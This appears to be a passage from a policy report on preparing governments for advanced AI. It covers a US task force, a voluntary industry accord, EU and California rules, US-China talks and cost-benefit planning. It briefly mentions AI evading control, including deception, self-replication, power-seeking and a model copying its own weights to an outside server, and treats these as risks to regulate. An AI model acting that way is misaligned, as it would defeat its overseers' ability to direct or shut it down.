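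Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that under its charter the Force will leave industry as the main manager of AI risk. The Force can recommend ways to strengthen the federal response, but only under powers the government already has. It therefore cannot recommend asking Congress for authority to shut down privately owned machines. Players in RAND's games wanted that authority and could not be sure they had it. The White House can extend the Force beyond 120 days or pass its work to a permanent agency, and that decision may matter more than the Force's report.

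### The White House accord

The accord that preceded the Force is a voluntary agreement between Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump calls it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. The company must also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
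2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The first layer addresses what happened at Hugging Face. The third could be the most valuable, since companies now do much of their own testing. But the accord names no common auditor and sets no standard method, Business Standard notes. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and agree with it what to examine. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, which governments deal with through accounting standards, licences and penalties. The accord provides none of these. Companies outside the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, have made no such promise.

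The six companies met members of the Force on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Several American deadlines now fall within seven weeks of each other.

| Due | Who has to act | What they have to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls | Voluntary |
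| 31 January 2027 | The six companies | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to hold a first board committee review | Voluntary |
| 31 January 2027 | AI Futures Steering Committee | Report to Congress on advanced AI and AGI | Law |
| About 12 February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force | Report on AI's risks and the federal government's role | Presidential instruction |

The company deadlines are easy to check, which improves on the original text. But meeting them shows only that a team or an auditor exists, and a company could meet them all while its controls remained poor. The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may later make sense.

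### Laws that bind AI companies

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how they can comply. Every developer that signs it must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible causes including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and AI that improves other AI.

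Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The code also sets deadlines for telling the authorities about serious incidents:

| Incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside server | 5 days |
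| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. This makes the European rules formally the strongest in the documents discussed here. But the Commission has to detect a violation first, and companies based in California hold most of the evidence.

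California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is where a software explosion would begin.

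The law has two weak points. It counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground. Its maximum fine is also only $1 million per violation, whereas Europe's maximum of 3 percent of annual sales would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales.

The federal government may override the Californian law. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against differing state laws, which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator. If Congress passed it without writing equivalent duties into federal law, the United States would lose its most direct legal requirement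 on loss of control and have only the accord.

### Talks between the United States and China

A national law cannot stop anyone abroad from building a dangerous system. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow and included no way to check compliance, but it showed that the two governments could agree on a principle of human control.

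Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi had agreed in September 2026 on regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean that the two sides have agreed to discuss machines that outperform every human expert.

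The incident channel closely resembles the back channel that players in all four Robot Insurgency games wanted. Whether it would work depends partly on who answers, how quickly, and what each government has promised to disclose. An American official could only pass on what the companies had told Washington, so the channel relies on the domestic reporting system that Michael has not yet built. The agreement doesn't limit what either country may develop.

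### The case for restraint

The Trump administration's argument against limits on AI is mainly about China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind increases the danger from adversaries and the leading country can better deal with whatever risks appear. If American rules slowed only American companies, the most capable systems might come from a government that the United States cannot inspect or influence.

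The administration also thinks companies should manage the risks themselves. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called warnings of existential danger alarmist and said people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility". This is partly reasonable, because the companies' staff know far more about their models than officials do.

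Another argument against regulating early is that rules can become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, but this threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broader "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or respond too late if they wait for proof. Economists who expect AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over a decade would also argue that heavy regulation could cost more than the harm it prevents.

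Clayton's argument is strongest for dangers that come from a rival, such as cyberattacks or new weapons, and much weaker for misalignment. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would threaten Americans whichever country built it, and the leading country would probably face the problem first, with the least time to solve it. Trump also says that the United States has "a very big lead" over China. If he is right, American companies could give up some of that lead to do safety checks. A small lead would strengthen the case for hurrying, but also the case for using the new talks to slow both sides down.

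The argument also concerns limits on developers, and many of the measures governments lack would not limit anyone. Officials could decide who has the authority to disconnect a compromised data centre, or make incident reports compulsory, without delaying any models. The Force's review of reporting systems and emergency powers covers some of these measures. Its charter lets it recommend improvements, but only Congress could grant new legal powers.

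## How to plan when the date is unknown

A government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still work out which preparations are worth paying for by comparing the cost of each with the harm it would prevent.

### When preparation pays

Suppose preparing for an AI emergency costs 1 and facing it unprepared costs 50. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it pays whenever the chance of the emergency is above 1 in 50, or 2 percent. If it prevents only half the loss, it pays above 4 percent. In general, preparation pays when:

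chance of emergency > total cost of preparing / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

The total cost can be much larger than the budget, because some safety measures delay useful products. If each unit is $1 billion, a rule that made a $30 trillion economy 0.1 percent smaller for one year would add 30 units to the cost. The table shows how likely the emergency must be for preparation to break even.

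| Total cost of preparing | Prevents all of the loss | Prevents half | Prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with no effect on growth | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 5, including 4 in lost growth | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 31, including 30 in lost growth | 62% | Never pays | Never pays |

Suppose an emergency would cause a loss of 100, and a measure would halve that loss. An official who puts the chance of an emergency at 5 percent would expect the measure to save 2.5, while one who puts it at 50 percent would expect it to save 25. Both should support the measure if it costs 1, but they would disagree if it cost 5. Disputes about dates and probabilities therefore matter most for expensive measures, such as those that slow growth.

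Waiting for a warning is sometimes cheaper than preparing now. An official who waits pays for preparation only if a warning comes, but loses 50 if it comes too late. If the emergency has a 10 percent chance of happening and timely preparation prevents the whole loss, waiting is better as long as the chance of a late warning is below about 18 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. The comparison holds for anything that takes years to build, because the warning would probably come too late, though nobody knows the odds for AI as insurers do for house fires.

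Sarma and colleagues also set out the case against preparing too much. Strict rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open models and stop people from starting useful research. Officials may give these harms too little weight because a disaster is easy to see, while nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

### Actions that work in every scenario

Robust planning is meant to reduce the need for a probability. Planners look for an action that does acceptably well in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in most of them. One way is to calculate each action's "regret", which is how much worse it turns out than the best action available in the same scenario. The losses in this table are invented.

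| Action | AI progress stalls | AGI around 2040 | Superintelligence by 2030 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Build expertise and emergency plans | 1 | 3 | 25 | 15 |
| Strictly limit AI development | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

Building expertise is the best action only if AGI arrives around 2040, but it is never much worse than the alternatives. Its largest regret is 15, which occurs if superintelligence arrives by 2030. In that case, strict limits would have done better.

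Even with this method, planners need at least a rough idea of what is likely before they decide which scenarios to include. If every loss in the 2030 column were four times as large, strict limits would have the smallest maximum regret, even if the 2030 scenario had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

A "no-regret" measure is worth taking even if AGI never arrives. Better cyber defences probably qualify. Planners also apply the term to many measures that are only low-regret, such as the emergency plans in the table, which waste 1 if AI stalls.

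### Matching the timing to the evidence

Sarma and colleagues, whose review language models mostly drafted, want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to pick a date and plan around it. They recommend different timing for different fields:

| Field | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous ability first exists, planning for the earlier plausible dates | By the time a product is on sale, it may be too late |
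| Research and innovation | Continuously | Training people and building computing facilities takes years, so stopping and starting is expensive |
| Jobs and education | When wages, employment or productivity change | Officials can measure the effects and adjust |

Waiting for evidence of job losses works only if the government can then respond quickly. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration. Even if a government delays paying benefits, it would need to build the system for delivering them in advance. After its economic games, RAND recommended real-time monitoring of the labour market, and trials of shorter working weeks and universal basic income before any crisis.

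If AGI arrives in 2028, a five-year recruitment programme will have achieved little. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of what they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, so they favour starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly. For example, deciding who may order a compromised data centre to disconnect should take months at most.

### Testing two triggers for a new plan

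Sarma and colleagues also want governments to agree on triggers, meaning observable events that would make them reassess their plans. They give two examples of events that should lead planners to revise any assumption that AGI is far away.

The first is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, far longer than METR can measure reliably. Its results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from well below 80 hours to well above.

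Company claims don't settle the matter. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI might be six to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reported 30-hour conversion of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take a person far longer than a few weeks. But software can check every step of such a proof, and the best models still fall short on ordinary office work.

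The trigger also doesn't specify whether one impressive project would be enough. A clearer version might require AI to complete eight out of ten unfamiliar three-week projects, with independent engineers judging whether they would be willing to maintain the code.

The second trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether this has happened depends on what a company counts:

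- Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).
- Anthropic later said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May.
- In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

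Anthropic passed the halfway mark long ago if judged by code, but by August it had not done so if judged by who leads the research. At the same average monthly increase, it would pass that mark around February 2027. Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26 percent figure. The code figure for January is higher than the one for May, so Cherny and the company may have been counting different things.

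MacAskill and Moorhouse had already proposed almost the same trigger, the point at which AI automates half of machine-learning researchers' work. They worry that if each advance is modest, people will never agree that something serious is happening. A threshold agreed in advance would help, but only if outsiders can check it. It should also be paired with a measure of how fast AI is progressing because, as Sarma and colleagues note, companies may need more automation just to maintain the present pace.

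Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and topped many benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and people still dispute what those results mean. Their review, written in early 2026, lists FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a test on which AI remained well below experts. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the test's hardest tier, according to QbitAI, but this did not settle how close AI was to AGI. A trigger could instead require a named official to review the plan within 30 days and publish the reasons for changing or keeping it.

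### What planners recommend doing now

Most planners agree on the cheap measures, which are easy to support because they restrict nobody. The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence, which Bengio co-chairs with Akiko Murakami of Japan's AI Safety Institute, argued in May 2026 that policymakers should prepare for AGI instead of trying to predict it, and recommended scenario planning and no-regret actions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* asks for more technical experts throughout government, faster policymaking, and scenarios with specific numbers. These measures would help a government notice and understand a problem, but would not by themselves stop a misaligned system.

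In July the World Economic Forum council added that progress in AI might show up in cybersecurity before benchmarks. The attack on Hugging Face that month fits this idea. But hacking has a clear test of success, so AI's skill at it is a better warning of cyberattacks than of AGI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems governments can leave for future AI to solve. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, spending more now to find drugs without it has limited value. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later. But a small group might use AI to seize power before anyone has a superintelligence that could help prevent it, so governments can't leave that problem for later.

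Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. They could agree now that whoever wins will share the benefits, but the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards. A winner that had already signed might also break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard. One of their simpler proposals is to let civil servants who handle sensitive work use the best available AI models, and to start training those civil servants now.

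Another approach is to build resilience without relying on AGI forecasts. *Preparing despite uncertainty*, a response to MacAskill and Moorhouse on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers which of the challenges they list would remain if AGI came after 2030. It argues that current AI already creates some of the same pressures. Observer claims that even if progress stopped today, institutions and labour markets would need more than a decade to absorb the existing technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for withstanding AI failures take the same approach. Such measures are useful even if progress is slow, but they offer less protection against systems that companies use only internally.

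People who expect AGI later also have less reason to delay preparing than they once did. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, "short timelines" meant AGI in 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, and people considered that soon enough to start preparing. Many who now defend "long timelines" give the same range.

### Slowing development on purpose

Some people inside the industry would like more time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that a slightly slower pace would be good, Hindustan Times reports. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators could make a slowdown easier to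 check, but having them does not by itself slow development.

The AI Futures Project goes much further in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public so that governments can see what companies are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the major powers accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. The project recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen.

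Open research would make cheating easier to spot, but it could also help anyone outside the deal to catch up. People would also wait years longer for whatever growth and medical advances superintelligence could bring, which would be a large loss. Suppose that loss equals 5 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy, and the deal halves the risk of catastrophe. The deal would then be worthwhile if that risk were above 10 percent without it. The concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, who put the risk at 20 percent, should therefore accept the deal, while the sceptics, who put it at 0.12 percent, should refuse.

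Governments could prepare for a slowdown in AI development without starting one. For any agreement to work, inspectors would need ways to count chips and check how data centres use them. Developing those methods now would cost little compared with a delay of several years, and would let governments choose a slowdown later if the evidence became more alarming.

The AI Futures Project also recommends testing any policy by writing a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds, and thinks most AI proposals would fail this test. Writing the story can reveal a missing step, but a persuasive story can also make an unlikely plan feel realistic.

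MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest other ways to make the fastest period of progress more manageable. A country could build a large enough lead to slow down safely, or governments could require safety tests before release, ideally under an international agreement. They also suggest speeding up work on algorithms now, which would leave fewer software improvements for a later, more sudden explosion. This is risky because, if software is still far from its limits, the policy would bring the explosion closer without making it much smaller.

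### Objections to preparing early

Sarma and colleagues warn that people could defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 50 million units, for example, has an expected loss of 50 units, the same as a certain loss of 50. Planners can guard against this by asking how much a measure would reduce the danger and what evidence supports that figure. They should also weigh speculative benefits against equally speculative harms. A ban might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also push research into secret laboratories.

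Money and attention are limited, so preparing for superintelligence could take them away from people whom AI harms today. Some measures, such as independent testing and compulsory incident reports, could help with both problems by exposing biased or unreliable systems as well as dangerous ones. But research on controlling superintelligence doesn't help someone who has lost a benefit payment because of a faulty algorithm. Governments should make that trade-off openly and give present harms a separate budget.

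Forecasts of AGI can also intensify the race to build it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chip companies began planning around it, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could likewise attract investment and convince governments that they must beat their rivals. Keeping forecasts secret would not help much, because AI companies already make their own. Forecasts that also show how the risks change if countries cooperate would at least give governments something to consider besides the date.

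Finally, rules written early may not suit the technology that developers eventually build. Sarma and colleagues prefer to invest in expertise and testing, which remain useful if developers change their methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to "if-then commitments", which require extra safeguards only once a test finds a dangerous ability. These impose little burden until then, but they work only if the test is the right one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want countries to agree on rules for outer space early, because the last major space treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A badly designed treaty on AI could last just as long. An expiry date would force governments to reconsider it, but would also give countries a convenient moment to leave.
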